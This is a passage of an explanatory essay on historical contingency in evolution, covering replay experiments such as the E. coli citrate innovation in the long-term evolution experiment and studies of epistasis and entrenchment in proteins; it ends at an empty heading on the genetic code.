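In the real experiment, the founders differed greatly in fitness on maltose, but their descendants mostly converged. By the end, adaptation had the largest effect on fitness, while history and chance had little. The founders' differences in cell size, however, largely persisted, and chance accounted for a larger share of the outcome than it did for fitness.

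Fitness converged and cell size did not because selection acts on fitness directly and on cell size only as far as size affects fitness. In a population that grows badly on maltose, any mutation that repairs its particular weakness will spread fast, while a population that already grows well has only smaller improvements left, so the worse populations catch up. Cell size was only weakly correlated with fitness, so bacteria of different sizes could do about equally well and nothing made their sizes converge. Fitness behaved somewhat like the share of red balls in the balancing urn, and cell size more like the share in the Polya urn.

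Although the populations converged in fitness, they had not necessarily become genetically alike. LTEE bacteria had acquired an average of only seven or eight mutations in their first 2,000 generations, and another thousand generations on maltose would probably add a few more without replacing the existing ones.

Later experiments have produced more mixed results. Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, let sixteen populations of *E. coli* evolve for 1,000 generations in four environments with different foods, then moved them all to a fifth environment for another 1,000. The populations' final fitness depended on their earlier environment. Populations from acetate and gluconate were about equally fit when they entered the final environment, but those from acetate ended up fitter. However, the researchers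 found no sign that the earlier environment influenced which genes mutated in the second phase.

Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013), in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, had reported nearly the reverse. They passed sixty lineages of a plant virus, with six different histories of infecting plants among them, through tobacco fifteen times. How infectious and harmful a lineage was beforehand generally did not predict how infectious and harmful it was afterwards, except for infectivity on one of the four plant species. But 68 of the 94 earlier mutations remained, and only ten of the 113 new ones occurred in more than one lineage.

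The genetic results conflict less than they seem to. Plucain and colleagues tested whether the past affected which genes mutated next, and with just 31 new mutations they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Bedhomme and colleagues mainly found that old mutations stayed. The results for fitness-related traits do conflict, but the choice of final environment may explain why. The sixty virus lineages were probably returning to a host their ancestor had already adapted to, tobacco, whereas the bacteria faced conditions new to all of them.

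### How deep the history goes

If a thousand generations of separate history can have a lasting effect, a longer history might have one that selection can't remove. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski tested this in *How the Footprint of History Shapes the Evolution of Digital Organisms* (2021). Digital organisms are computer programs that evolve because they copy themselves with occasional errors and compete with one another, and researchers can keep a perfect record of their ancestry. The team let ten populations evolve from one ancestor, then took organisms from an early, a middle and a late point in each population's history and replayed their evolution in two new environments.

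Genome length, which selection affected only weakly, depended mainly on history and chance, much as cell size had in the bacteria. When the new environment rewarded some of the same abilities as the old one, history affected fitness as much as adaptation did in the populations with the longest past. Adaptation had a much larger effect than even the longest history when the new environment rewarded different abilities. History probably matters more in a similar environment because the old abilities remain useful there, so populations that have acquired different ones keep their different advantages. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that the fitness of real bacteria can depend on both distant ancestry and recent adaptation, but that only the recent history had predictable effects.

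Comparing how two species evolve in the laboratory is in effect a historical difference experiment whose first phase, their separate evolution in nature, lasted far longer than any laboratory experiment could. Budding yeast (baker's yeast) and fission yeast share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but their lineages separated so long ago that the genes are no longer in the same order. An earlier team had let budding yeast evolve for 10,000 generations, and N'Guessan and colleagues did the same with fission yeast, in the same medium and the same kind of plate. They lost five of their fifteen populations to contamination and pipetting errors, leaving ten.

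Within each species, the same genes changed in multiple populations, but these genes differed between the two species. The earlier team had found 189 genes that changed in at least six budding yeast populations, and N'Guessan and colleagues found 19 that changed in at least two of their ten fission yeast populations. The two counts aren't comparable because there were many more budding yeast populations. The most common adaptation in fission yeast was a change in how the cells process sugar that made them less dependent on oxygen. It had not appeared in the budding yeast populations, although some wild fission yeasts have evolved something similar.

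The cultures sat unshaken under lids, so oxygen was scarce. Budding yeast copes well with that because it ferments sugar efficiently and can survive without the DNA in its mitochondria, the parts of the cell that use oxygen. Fission yeast needs that DNA to survive, so the same conditions affected the two species differently. Their different adaptations may reflect this as much as any difference in which mutations were available.

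### When an early gain closes off a later one

Contingency doesn't always require a long history. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) grew *E. coli* in shaken flasks, where conditions are much the same throughout, and in culture tubes, which have plenty of oxygen at the surface and little at the bottom. In tubes, populations typically evolve to form a biofilm, a mat of cells held together by tiny fibres, which lets some cells live at the surface while others remain below.

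The researchers deleted a gene that the bacteria need to make these fibres. Making a weak biofilm uses energy and brings little benefit, so the bacteria without the gene at first outcompeted normal ones in both containers. The team then let 24 populations evolve for 215 generations, six for each combination of strain and container. In tubes, the normal strain evolved stronger biofilms and ended up fitter than the altered strain had been at the start. The altered strain in tubes became only about 4 percent fitter than its ancestor, while the other three groups improved by 29 to 40 percent. *E. coli* has other, normally silent genes for similar fibres, but no altered population regained the ability to form a biofilm.

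The altered bacteria seem to have been stuck near a local fitness peak, a set of genes that no readily available mutation would improve much. But the researchers made the deletion themselves, so the experiment shows what such a mutation does, not how often one would take over a population on its own. Also, 215 generations is a short time from which to conclude that the bacteria would stay stuck.

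### The pattern across studies and its limits

Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and that outcomes diverge more the longer populations have been separated or the more their environments have differed. The newer replay experiments fit this conclusion if "repeatable" means similar fitness or changes in the same genes, since the exact mutations usually differ. However, several features of the experiments make repeatable outcomes more likely.

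Repeatability depends partly on population size. The *lacI* mutation arises about 1.7 times per ten million cells per generation. The populations that Karkare and colleagues studied had an effective size of 33 million, so about six new copies arose every generation. Many disappeared by chance, but new ones kept arising. At the same mutation rate, a population of ten thousand would get a new copy only about once in 600 generations, so chance would have much more influence on which useful mutation came first.

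The environments are also simple and constant. Most experiments have no predators, seasons or catastrophes, so they leave out the mass extinctions that Gould's better argument depends on. The results from culture tubes suggest that even a little spatial structure can let an early mutation have lasting effects.

The number of replicates limits what anyone can conclude about necessity. If all twelve LTEE populations evolve some trait, its chance of evolving in each population could still be as low as 78 percent, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. An outcome with a 5 percent chance in each population would be absent from all twelve more than half the time.

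Finally, the histories are short. Eighty-two thousand generations would be about two million years for humans, which is long for an experiment but brief compared with the time since the two yeasts separated. Short experiments can also miss rare events. If Lenski had stopped the LTEE at 30,000 generations, its twelve populations would have looked considerably more alike, because the bacteria that eat citrate appeared only after about 31,000.

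## The citrate-eating bacteria and the replays from frozen ancestors

The growth medium in the LTEE contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, a compound common in citrus fruit, as of glucose. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the recipe to the microbiologist Bernard Davis, who noticed in the 1940s that citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria. Later laboratories kept the recipe, though the citrate is unrelated to the purpose of the LTEE. *E. coli* can digest citrate that is already inside the cell, but when oxygen is present it has no working transporter to bring citrate in. Microbiologists use this inability to tell *E. coli* from related species, and before the LTEE they had recorded only one spontaneous mutant that overcame it.

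In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so Lenski's group discarded the culture and restarted the population from its 33,000-generation sample. Three weeks later the flask was cloudy again, and this time the researchers tested the bacteria and found that they could grow on citrate alone. The bacteria carried mutations that no other LTEE population had, so they were not contaminants.

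In tests of older samples, citrate users first appeared at about 31,500 generations, when they made up 0.5 percent of the population. Their share rose to 19 percent by generation 32,500 and fell to about 1 percent by 33,000. Then they took over, and the population grew several-fold. Blount suspects that the early citrate users grew so poorly on citrate that a rival lineage with a new mutation for using glucose nearly displaced them.

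### Two explanations for the long wait

None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by 60,000 generations. One possible reason is that growth on citrate requires a very rare mutation, such as a particular rearrangement of the chromosome, which could have happened in any population at any time. Alternatively, an ordinary mutation might be enough, but only in a cell that already has certain earlier mutations. Biologists use the term "potentiating mutation" for an earlier mutation that makes a later innovation possible or more likely.

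Both explanations fit a long wait and a single success. Researchers can better distinguish them by restarting evolution from frozen samples taken at many points in the population's past, much as engineers can branch a training run from a checkpoint. If citrate use required only a rare mutation, the original ancestor should produce citrate users as often as a clone from generation 32,000 does. If it also required potentiating mutations, clones that already carry them should produce citrate users more often.

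### The three replays

Blount, Borland and Lenski published three replay experiments in 2008. For the flask replay, they started new populations from clones taken at twelve points in the original population's history and transferred them daily, using nearly the same procedure as the LTEE. For the two plate replays, they grew dense cultures, spread them on plates where citrate was the only food, and waited weeks for colonies to appear.

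| Replay | Populations or cultures | Citrate users | Generations of the founding clones | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flasks, about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) | 0.0085 |
| Plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) | 0.08 |

The researchers calculated the p-values by comparing the average founding generation of the citrate users with the averages from a million random reshufflings, in which every culture was equally likely to succeed. In the flask replay, the average was 31,750, compared with an expected 24,917. The largest replay gave the weakest result, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced two citrate users. The three replays combined give p < 0.0001. This may slightly overstate the significance, since the two smaller replays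 used the same clones, but the trend was in the same direction in all three, and no clone from before generation 20,000 produced citrate users.

The rare-mutation explanation was still partly right. In further tests, 280 cultures of clones that had already produced citrate users once yielded two more, which implies about 6.6 such mutations per 10¹³ cells per generation. The team found none among 8.4 × 10¹² ancestral cells. If three had been expected, the chance of finding none would have been only 5 percent (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so the ancestor's rate is probably below 3/(8.4 × 10¹²), or 3.6 per 10¹³. Potentiation seems to have at least roughly doubled the rate, though an estimate from two mutants is rough. Even the higher rate is hundreds of times lower than that of a typical single-letter DNA change. An unrelated mutation was equally frequent in the ancestor and the later clones, so the later clones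 were not simply mutating faster.

### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 clones from the population and divided the evolution of citrate use into three stages. During potentiation, earlier mutations accumulated and made the trait accessible. Actualization was the mutation that first allowed growth on citrate, and refinement was the later improvement of that growth.

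The actualizing mutation was a copying error that duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, including *citT*, the gene for a citrate transporter that *E. coli* normally makes only when there is no oxygen. One copy of *citT* ended up behind the promoter of a nearby gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, and this one works in the presence of oxygen, so the cell now made the transporter in the LTEE flasks. When the team inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into a potentiated clone, the bacteria could grow on citrate, but only weakly and after a delay of more than 60 hours, much longer than the 24 hours between transfers in the LTEE.

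Refinement made growth on citrate much faster. The early citrate users acquired extra copies of the new arrangement, and Blount and colleagues produced strong growth by adding many copies to a potentiated clone. Barrick's laboratory later reported that a mutation activating another transporter gene, *dctA*, was critical. The *citT* transporter expels a smaller compound, such as succinate, for each citrate it brings in, and the *dctA* transporter recovers that compound.

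The potentiating mutations are harder to identify because their only known effect was to make the evolution of citrate use, a very rare event, somewhat more likely. Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor and into clones from three lineages that had coexisted in the population since before generation 20,000. All four strains could then grow on citrate, but only the clone from the lineage that had produced the citrate users grew quickly and consistently. The effect of the actualizing mutation therefore depended on the cell's other mutations, an interaction that biologists call epistasis.

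The replays fit this, since eight of the 37 clones from that lineage produced citrate users, compared with four of the 152 from the other two. Because all three lineages produced some citrate users and the early clones produced none, the researchers inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one from before the lineages split and one from afterwards. They also considered whether an earlier mutation had made the duplication physically easier, but that looks less likely because the citrate users in the replays had activated *citT* in many different ways. Some had duplications with different endpoints, and others had a mobile piece of DNA with its own promoter next to the gene.

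Quandt and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified one likely potentiating mutation. It is in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme the cell uses to process acetate. The mutation improved growth on acetate, which *E. coli* releases as waste when it grows on glucose, so it could spread long before it was of any use for citrate. It then helped the first weak citrate users avoid extinction. Once their descendants used citrate well, the mutation became harmful, and further mutations in *gltA* compensated for it.

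### Potential lost and regained

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the population's route to using citrate was less direct than the steady progress implied by the word "potentiation". They inserted one copy of the active *citT* arrangement into the ancestor and 24 later clones, and competed each altered strain against a matching strain without it.

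In the ancestor and other early clones, the mutation raised fitness by about 1.7 percent, which is barely distinguishable from zero. In clones from generations 10,000 to 20,000 on the lineage that later evolved citrate use, it lowered fitness by about 5 percent. The effect was close to zero in clones from generations 25,000 to 27,000, and by generation 29,000 the mutation was beneficial again, raising fitness by about 2.4 percent. In some clones from side branches, it lowered fitness by more than 20 percent, and in the two of these clones that the team examined closely, it greatly delayed the start of growth.

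So the ancestor could probably have taken the first step with a slight gain in fitness, but its descendants lost that possibility for thousands of generations. Leon and colleagues suspect that a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that affects central metabolism, caused the loss. All twelve LTEE populations have acquired *nadR* mutations, so some of the others may also have lost the possibility and not regained it.

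Early in the experiment, a slight advantage was also not enough. Mutations that improved growth on glucose were common and had large effects, and a lineage with one of them would usually have eliminated a weak citrate user before it could acquire the mutations that would refine its use of citrate. By generation 29,000, most of the large improvements had been used up, and a gain of 2.4 percent was among the largest still available. Leon and colleagues therefore attribute the timing to both the state of the genome in which the mutation occurred and the strength of the competition.

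Competition over glucose cannot fully explain the 2008 results, though, because later clones still produced more citrate users on the plates, which contained no glucose. A better explanation for that part of the trend is that the ancestor grew poorly on citrate, even with many copies of the new arrangement.

### The challenge from direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was an artifact of the LTEE's conditions. They either gave bacteria citrate as their only food or added a little glucose or glycerol and left the cultures for a week between transfers. They isolated 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. Strains without *citT* never evolved to use citrate, and the four mutants they sequenced had the same general kind of mutation as the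 LTEE bacteria.

Most of these citrate users came from K-12, a different laboratory strain. But the researchers also tested the LTEE's own ancestor, and six of its twelve flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks. This is their most important result for contingency, because those bacteria had none of the mutations that accumulated in the LTEE. Five of the six came from flasks with glycerol and only one from a flask with glucose, after eight weekly transfers. All six grew weakly, and the team did not continue the cultures long enough to see refinement. Even so, the results mean that the very low mutation rate Blount measured for the ancestor applies to his plates and not to every situation in which it is exposed to citrate.

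Blount and Lenski replied in *On the Evolution of Citrate Use*, an essay on Lenski's blog. According to the biology blog Sandwalk (2016), the speed of the new results was one of the points they discussed. Leon and colleagues later argued in more detail that direct selection would hide the effects of potentiating mutations, even if those mutations were decisive under daily transfers. When bacteria spend days with only citrate to eat, any cell with a mutation that lets it use citrate has an enormous advantage, even if the mutation delays growth on glucose. In the LTEE, that delay can be fatal to a lineage because new glucose arrives every day.

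In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor suggests that the wider dispute over whether these results support evolutionary theory is more about semantics than science. But how much the LTEE bacteria depended on their history is an empirical question. Minnich and Hovde (2025) returned to it in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, with two arguments against contingency.

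They first argue that selection in the LTEE was intermittent. Gene duplications are common and easily reversed. Extra copies of *citT* may help a cell after the glucose runs out but hurt it the next day, so cells with extra copies never become numerous. Weekly transfers let these cells multiply, so one of them is more likely to put *citT* behind an active promoter.

Their other argument concerns the strain. The LTEE's ancestor belongs to *E. coli* B, which has a five-letter deletion in *dcuS*, a gene that bacteria need to switch on *dctA*. K-12 has a working copy, so it needs only the *citT* change to use citrate fully, while B also needs a mutation that activates *dctA*. Minnich and Hovde put the probability of both mutations at about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁴ per cell, and think this explains the long wait without the need for potentiation. With about 500 million cells per flask per day, the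 twelve populations together produced roughly 3 × 10¹³ cells in 33,000 generations. The expected number of successes is then about 0.3, which is compatible with the one that occurred.

But the calculation treats the two changes as a single event. In the LTEE, weak citrate users existed for over a thousand generations before the strong ones took over, so their ability to survive until then mattered a great deal. The deletion in *dcuS* also cannot explain the trend in the 2008 replays, because every clone in those replays descended from the same B ancestor.

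Minnich and Hovde add that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. They report no test of this with daily transfers in their letter. If they are right, a deletion in the ancestry of strain B, before the experiment began in 1988, had a large effect on what its descendants could easily evolve. That would also be historical contingency.

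The two sets of experiments are compatible because their conditions differed. With a week between transfers and little food except citrate, evolving citrate use is nearly inevitable for K-12, which did so in 15 of 16 flasks at the LTEE's citrate concentration, and the LTEE's ancestor does so fairly often. With daily transfers and fresh glucose, citrate use evolved in only one of twelve populations. The replays are good evidence that its chances depended on earlier mutations, but weaker evidence of how much, since they produced only 17 citrate users.

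### Replaying an extinction

In this same LTEE flask, a lineage that could not use citrate survived alongside the citrate users because it grew better on glucose and also evolved to eat compounds that the citrate users released. The lineage went extinct between generations 43,500 and 44,000, but this extinction did not happen again in any of forty restarted populations.

Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the extinction happened because the citrate users had evolved into superior competitors. New mutations take hundreds of generations to spread in the LTEE, so the responsible mutants should already have been well established in the last sample before the extinction, and most replays from that sample should also have ended in extinction. The team ran twenty replays from that sample and, for comparison, twenty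 from generation 40,000, each for 500 generations. None of the twenty replays from the later sample ended in extinction, so the chance of extinction from that sample is unlikely to have been above about 14 percent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

When the team added a small number of non-users to citrate users from after the extinction, the non-users multiplied about a thousandfold within a week. Chance loss during the daily transfer is not a plausible cause either, because thousands of non-users normally survived it. That leaves a brief accident in the flask, such as the impure water that Lenski suspects. If so, the lineage died out while it was still well adapted to its normal environment, as in Gould's argument about catastrophes.

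## How earlier mutations decide which later ones a protein can take

In the population that evolved to eat citrate, the same mutation helped some cells and harmed others, depending on which mutations they already had. Biologists can measure this kind of epistasis more precisely within a single protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. A mutation in the protein's gene often replaces one of the twenty kinds of amino acid with another at a single position. Amino acids far apart on the chain may touch in the folded protein, so whether a replacement works can depend on which amino acids are at other positions.

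### An example with two mutations

Suppose a protein can acquire two mutations, A and B. Organisms with neither have a fitness of 1.00, those with only A have 1.02, those with only B have 0.97, and those with both have 1.06. On its own, B lowers fitness by 3 percent, so selection will usually eliminate it. Once A has spread, B raises fitness from 1.02 to 1.06, or about 4 percent, and selection favours it. B also makes A harder to lose. Losing A lowers fitness by about 2 percent when B is absent, but by 8.5 percent (from 1.06 to 0.97) when B is present.

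The usual measure of epistasis, E, compares the effect of both mutations together with the sum of their separate effects. With f for fitness, and f = 1 for an organism with neither mutation,

E = ln f(AB) − ln f(A) − ln f(B) = 0.0583 − 0.0198 + 0.0305 ≈ 0.069.

If the mutations did not interact, E would be zero and the double mutant's fitness would be 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99.

*Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection* (Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin, 2014) extends this measure to long series of substitutions, which are mutations that have spread through a whole population. A substitution is contingent on earlier ones if it was more beneficial, or less harmful, when it occurred than it would have been before them. It is entrenched by later ones if reversing it has become more harmful than it was at first. In the example, B is contingent on A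 and A is entrenched by B, and both effects have size 0.069.

These definitions cover only the dependence of one mutation on another. How much luck is involved depends on how A spreads. In a very large population, A would almost always spread eventually because it is beneficial, and B would follow. If A had no effect on fitness by itself, it could spread only by drift, so chance would determine whether B ever became useful. Biologists call a mutation like A permissive if it has little effect of its own but lets the protein tolerate a later one.

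Shah and colleagues simulated the evolution of a 238-amino-acid bacterial protein under purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations. They ran 100 simulations of 50 substitutions each, estimating the stability of each version of the protein with a computer model. About 79 percent of the pairs of substitutions they compared showed contingency, and 81 percent showed entrenchment. Moving a substitution earlier made it worse by 0.14 percent on average. In a population of 10,000, the size they assumed, a mutation with that disadvantage is nearly 100,000 times less likely to take over than one with no effect.

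When Shah and colleagues instead simulated selection for a different stability, beneficial substitutions tended to become easier to reverse over time, because mutations that each provide part of the required change make one another less necessary. Epistasis therefore does not always lead to entrenchment.

Simulations give conflicting results about how common entrenchment is, even under purifying selection. Schmelkin, Carnevale and colleagues (2025), in *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis*, found that a widely used type of model often lets proteins lose or gain fitness when they are supposed to be evolving neutrally. When they held fitness constant, they found surprisingly little entrenchment over realistic periods. They published the work in 2026 as *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*. Their criticism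 applies less clearly to Shah's simulations, in which fitness fell by only about 0.05 percent, but it is a good reason to rely more on experiments.

### Reconstructing ancient proteins

Experiments on a protein's history require its ancestors, which no longer exist. In ancestral protein reconstruction, researchers compare the protein's sequence in many living species and infer the family tree. They then use a statistical model of how often each amino acid replaces another to estimate the probability of each of the twenty amino acids at every position in an ancestor. They usually choose the most probable amino acid at each position, make the corresponding gene, and put it into living cells to see how the protein behaves.

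Harms and Thornton (2014) used this method in *Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution* to study a receptor that responds to the hormone cortisol. Its ancestor also responded to other hormones. Five substitutions made the receptor specific to cortisol, but the ancestor stopped working when the researchers added them. It tolerated them only if it also had two permissive substitutions, which had no detectable effect by themselves.

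The researchers then looked for other mutations that could have had the same effect. They made random mutants of the broken receptor and put them in yeast that could grow only with a working receptor. Among about 3,660 variants, they found three single mutations and one pair that restored the receptor about as well as the two historical substitutions. None of the four would have been permissive, because all of them damaged the original ancestor. The three single mutations switched it on without hormone, and the pair stopped it from working altogether.

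Finding no alternatives among 3,660 variants suggests that fewer than about 0.08 percent of such variants are permissive (3/3,660). Harms and Thornton explain that permissive mutations are so rare because each must strengthen the specific parts of the receptor that the five substitutions weaken, fit both the old shape and the new one, and avoid locking the receptor in its active state. Making the protein more stable in general is not enough. When the researchers added two stabilizing mutations far from the hormone's binding site, the broken receptor became about ten times less sensitive to cortisol.

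This is strong evidence that those five substitutions depended on an unlikely event. It is weaker evidence that cortisol specificity itself depended on one, because Harms and Thornton did not search for other mutations that could have produced it. They argue that any such mutations would disturb the same parts of the receptor, and so would need equally rare mutations for the receptor to tolerate them, but they did not test this.

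### The routes evolution did not take

Alternatives were plentiful in a different part of a related receptor. Starr (2018), in *Epistasis, Contingency, and Evolvability in the Sequence Space of Ancient Proteins*, describes an experiment first published with Lora Picton and Joseph Thornton in 2017. An ancient receptor recognised one short DNA sequence, and its descendant evolved to recognise another. Three substitutions in the part that touches the DNA changed which sequence it recognised, after eleven permissive substitutions elsewhere had strengthened its binding to DNA in general.

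The team kept the eleven permissive substitutions in place and made all 160,000 combinations of the twenty amino acids at four positions. They put the variants into yeast cells that glowed when the receptor bound to the DNA, sorted the cells by brightness, and sequenced them. Besides the historical version, 828 variants were specific to the new DNA sequence and bound it at least as well as the historical version did. The historical version had evolved from the ancestor in three steps, and 64 of the alternatives could also be reached within three steps without passing through a nonfunctional protein.

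The researchers also asked what would have happened if evolution had started from a different variant with the ancestral preference. More than 90 percent of these starting points could reach the new preference in three steps or fewer. But most pairs had no outcomes in common within that distance, so the sequence that produced the new function depended heavily on the starting point. Without the eleven permissive substitutions, there were about one-twentieth as many variants specific to the new DNA, and more than a quarter of the starting points had no working route to any of them.

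The results differ from those for the cortisol receptor partly because Harms and Thornton looked for other ways to permit the same five substitutions, while Starr's team looked for other ways to perform a function. The proteins also differ, since a general increase in DNA binding can help many variants at once. Starr concedes that the historical version may have had an advantage that the yeast experiment did not detect. Living species have kept that version, which could mean that it was better or that later substitutions entrenched it.

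### A billion years of Hsp90

Biologists already knew of individual cases of entrenchment, including a hormone receptor that Thornton's group could not restore to its old function by reversing the key substitutions. In *Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution*, Starr, Flynn and colleagues (2018) tested how common entrenchment was throughout one protein's history. Hsp90 helps other proteins fold, and yeast cannot live without it. Using sequences from 261 species, the team traced one section of the protein from the common ancestor of animals and fungi, about a billion years ago, to modern baker's yeast. They identified 98 ancestral amino acids that evolution had since replaced.

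They put the ancestral amino acids one at a time into the modern protein and estimated that 93 percent of them reduced the yeast's fitness. They also put the newer amino acids one at a time into the ancestral protein and estimated that 53 percent were harmful. Combining the two experiments, they concluded that 83 percent of the amino acids were contingent, entrenched or both. These estimates are uncertain. Other statistical methods gave estimates from 54 to 95 percent for the first experiment, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 53 percent figure is 27 to 96 percent.

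Most of the harm from reversals must come from epistasis within the protein, rather than from the newer amino acids being better in any version of it. The team tested this by rebuilding the whole section as it was about 450 million years ago, with 42 differences from the modern one. If each difference had the same effect as it did alone, the yeast's fitness would have been 0.65, but it was 0.99. The old amino acids worked well together and mostly failed only when surrounded by modern ones.

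The size of these effects depends heavily on the assay. Starr and colleagues reduced the amount of Hsp90 in the cells to about 1 percent of normal to make small differences visible. A typical reversal then lowered fitness by about 1 percent per generation, but they estimate that it would lower fitness by only about 0.0005 percent at normal Hsp90 levels. Selection can act on such a small difference only in populations larger than a few hundred thousand, and yeast populations may well be that large. In a much smaller population, drift could reverse many of these substitutions. *Comprehensive fitness maps of Hsp90 show widespread environmental dependence* reports that the effects of mutations in the protein also often change when yeast is under stress.

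Evidence from other proteins suggests entrenchment is common but not universal. *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope* compares two versions of an HIV surface protein. Swapping an amino acid from one version into the other was harmful on average, but at many positions it did no harm. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* finds strong entrenchment in vertebrate and insect genomes at sites where selection acts against change. At sites where selection favours change, the current amino acid tends to become less suitable over time, probably because the environment keeps changing.

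### How predictability fades

In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie and colleagues (2021) replayed the evolution of BCL-2 family proteins, which help control whether cells die. They started from several modern and reconstructed ancestral proteins and repeatedly selected each for the ability to bind particular partner proteins. As in the maltose experiment, they ran several replicates from each starting point to separate the effects of chance from those of history.

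The effect of chance stayed roughly constant over about a billion years of evolution, while the effect of history grew as the starting proteins became more distantly related. To find out why, the team took mutations that had repeatedly evolved from one starting protein and put them into the others. The mutations were enough to change binding in the original protein, but they were often incompatible with its relatives. The replays therefore diverged partly because different mutations worked in different proteins.

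In *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022) measured how quickly such differences build up. They studied the DNA-binding part of seven reconstructed and two living steroid receptors, spanning 700 million years. In each, they tested all 19 possible replacements at all 76 positions, again using yeast that glowed when the receptor worked. About 60 percent of the mutations had significantly different effects in different proteins. Most of these effects changed gradually and in no consistent direction, as if each later substitution nudged them up or down.

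For each mutation, Park and colleagues estimated a "memory half-life", the amount of sequence change after which the correlation between its old and new effects has halved. If the half-life is h, the correlation after an amount of change d is

(1/2)^(d/h).

With a half-life of 10 percent, for example, the correlation falls to one eighth after 30 percent of the sequence has changed. The shortest half-lives were about 3 percent. Roughly a quarter of the mutations had half-lives under 50 percent, and their effects in the earliest steroid receptor explained only a tenth of the variation in their effects in the human cortisol receptor. For the 54 percent of mutations with the longest half-lives, effects in the earliest receptor explained 98 percent of the variation.

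That last figure is less encouraging for prediction than it sounds, because most of the mutations whose effects never changed destroyed the protein's function every time. The assay cannot measure how badly a protein has failed once it stops working, so these mutations look especially stable. Only 5 percent of all mutations preserved function and had effects that did not differ significantly across the nine proteins. Biologists can therefore predict many of the changes a protein will never tolerate, but predicting which tolerable changes will still be available after a long time is much harder.

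### From proteins to whole organisms

Contingency in a protein's sequence may make little difference to the organism. The 450-million-year-old section of Hsp90 worked almost perfectly in modern yeast, even though many of its amino acids were harmful individually. An organism can also often solve a problem by changing a different gene, as some of the bacteria that evolved on lactose did. But more genes also give mutations more ways to interact. In one of the lactose populations, Karkare and colleagues found that the effect of disabling *lacI* changed from an 8.3 percent gain in fitness to a 0.9 percent loss within 500 generations. The likely cause was a piece of mobile DNA that had inserted itself next to another gene, *uspB*.

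In *Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance*, Petrungaro, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied such interactions on a much larger scale. They used 258 strains of *E. coli*, each missing a different gene, and evolved three populations of each strain under each of three antibiotics for up to three weeks. A robot adjusted the dose every 4.2 hours to keep growth at half its normal rate, so the dose measured how resistant the bacteria had become. For comparison, the team also evolved 36 populations of a reference strain under each drug.

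Resistance evolved in much the same way in most strains. The reference strain became about 70 times more resistant to nitrofurantoin, 300 times to trimethoprim and 390 times to mecillinam, and the same few genes mutated repeatedly. The missing gene explained 79 percent of the variation in resistance gained among populations for nitrofurantoin, 51 percent for mecillinam and 45 percent for trimethoprim, and chance explained nearly all the rest.

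Unlike in many earlier experiments, a strain's initial fitness did not predict how much it would improve. Initial resistance explained at most about 5 percent of the variation, and initial growth rate practically none. The function of the missing gene mattered instead, so Petrungaro and colleagues call the effect function-specific epistasis. Strains with a damaged efflux pump, which expels drugs from the cell, evolved resistance more slowly to all three antibiotics. Other functions mattered for only one drug. In strains without *lon*, a gene involved in breaking down proteins, none of the four genes that most often mutated under nitrofurantoin acquired a lasting mutation.

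The usual resistance mutations may stop working when the gene is missing, as B does without A. The team tested this by deleting seven of the important genes from bacteria that were already resistant. Deleting *tolC*, part of the efflux pump, removed much of the resistance to nitrofurantoin, but the other six deletions, including *lon*, made little difference. The researchers do not know why evolution without those six genes had taken another route or moved more slowly, since the usual mutations still provided resistance.

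So if a strain has lost a function that the experiment identified, biologists can predict that it will probably evolve resistance more slowly, and they can sometimes predict which common mutations it will lack. Predicting the effect of a drug that blocks the same function is harder. Domperidone, which inhibits the efflux pump, tended to slow the evolution of resistance to mecillinam, as the team expected, but not to trimethoprim. Telaprevir inhibits DnaK, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Deleting the *dnaK* gene had generally slowed the evolution of resistance, but telaprevir slowed it in some strains and sped it up in others.

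## The genetic code as a frozen accident

Many of the old amino acids in Hsp90 became hard to restore because the rest of the protein had since changed. Every protein in a cell depends on the genetic code, the rules cells use to translate genes into proteins. In 1968 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, suggested that this dependence could have made a partly arbitrary code permanent.

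### How the code works

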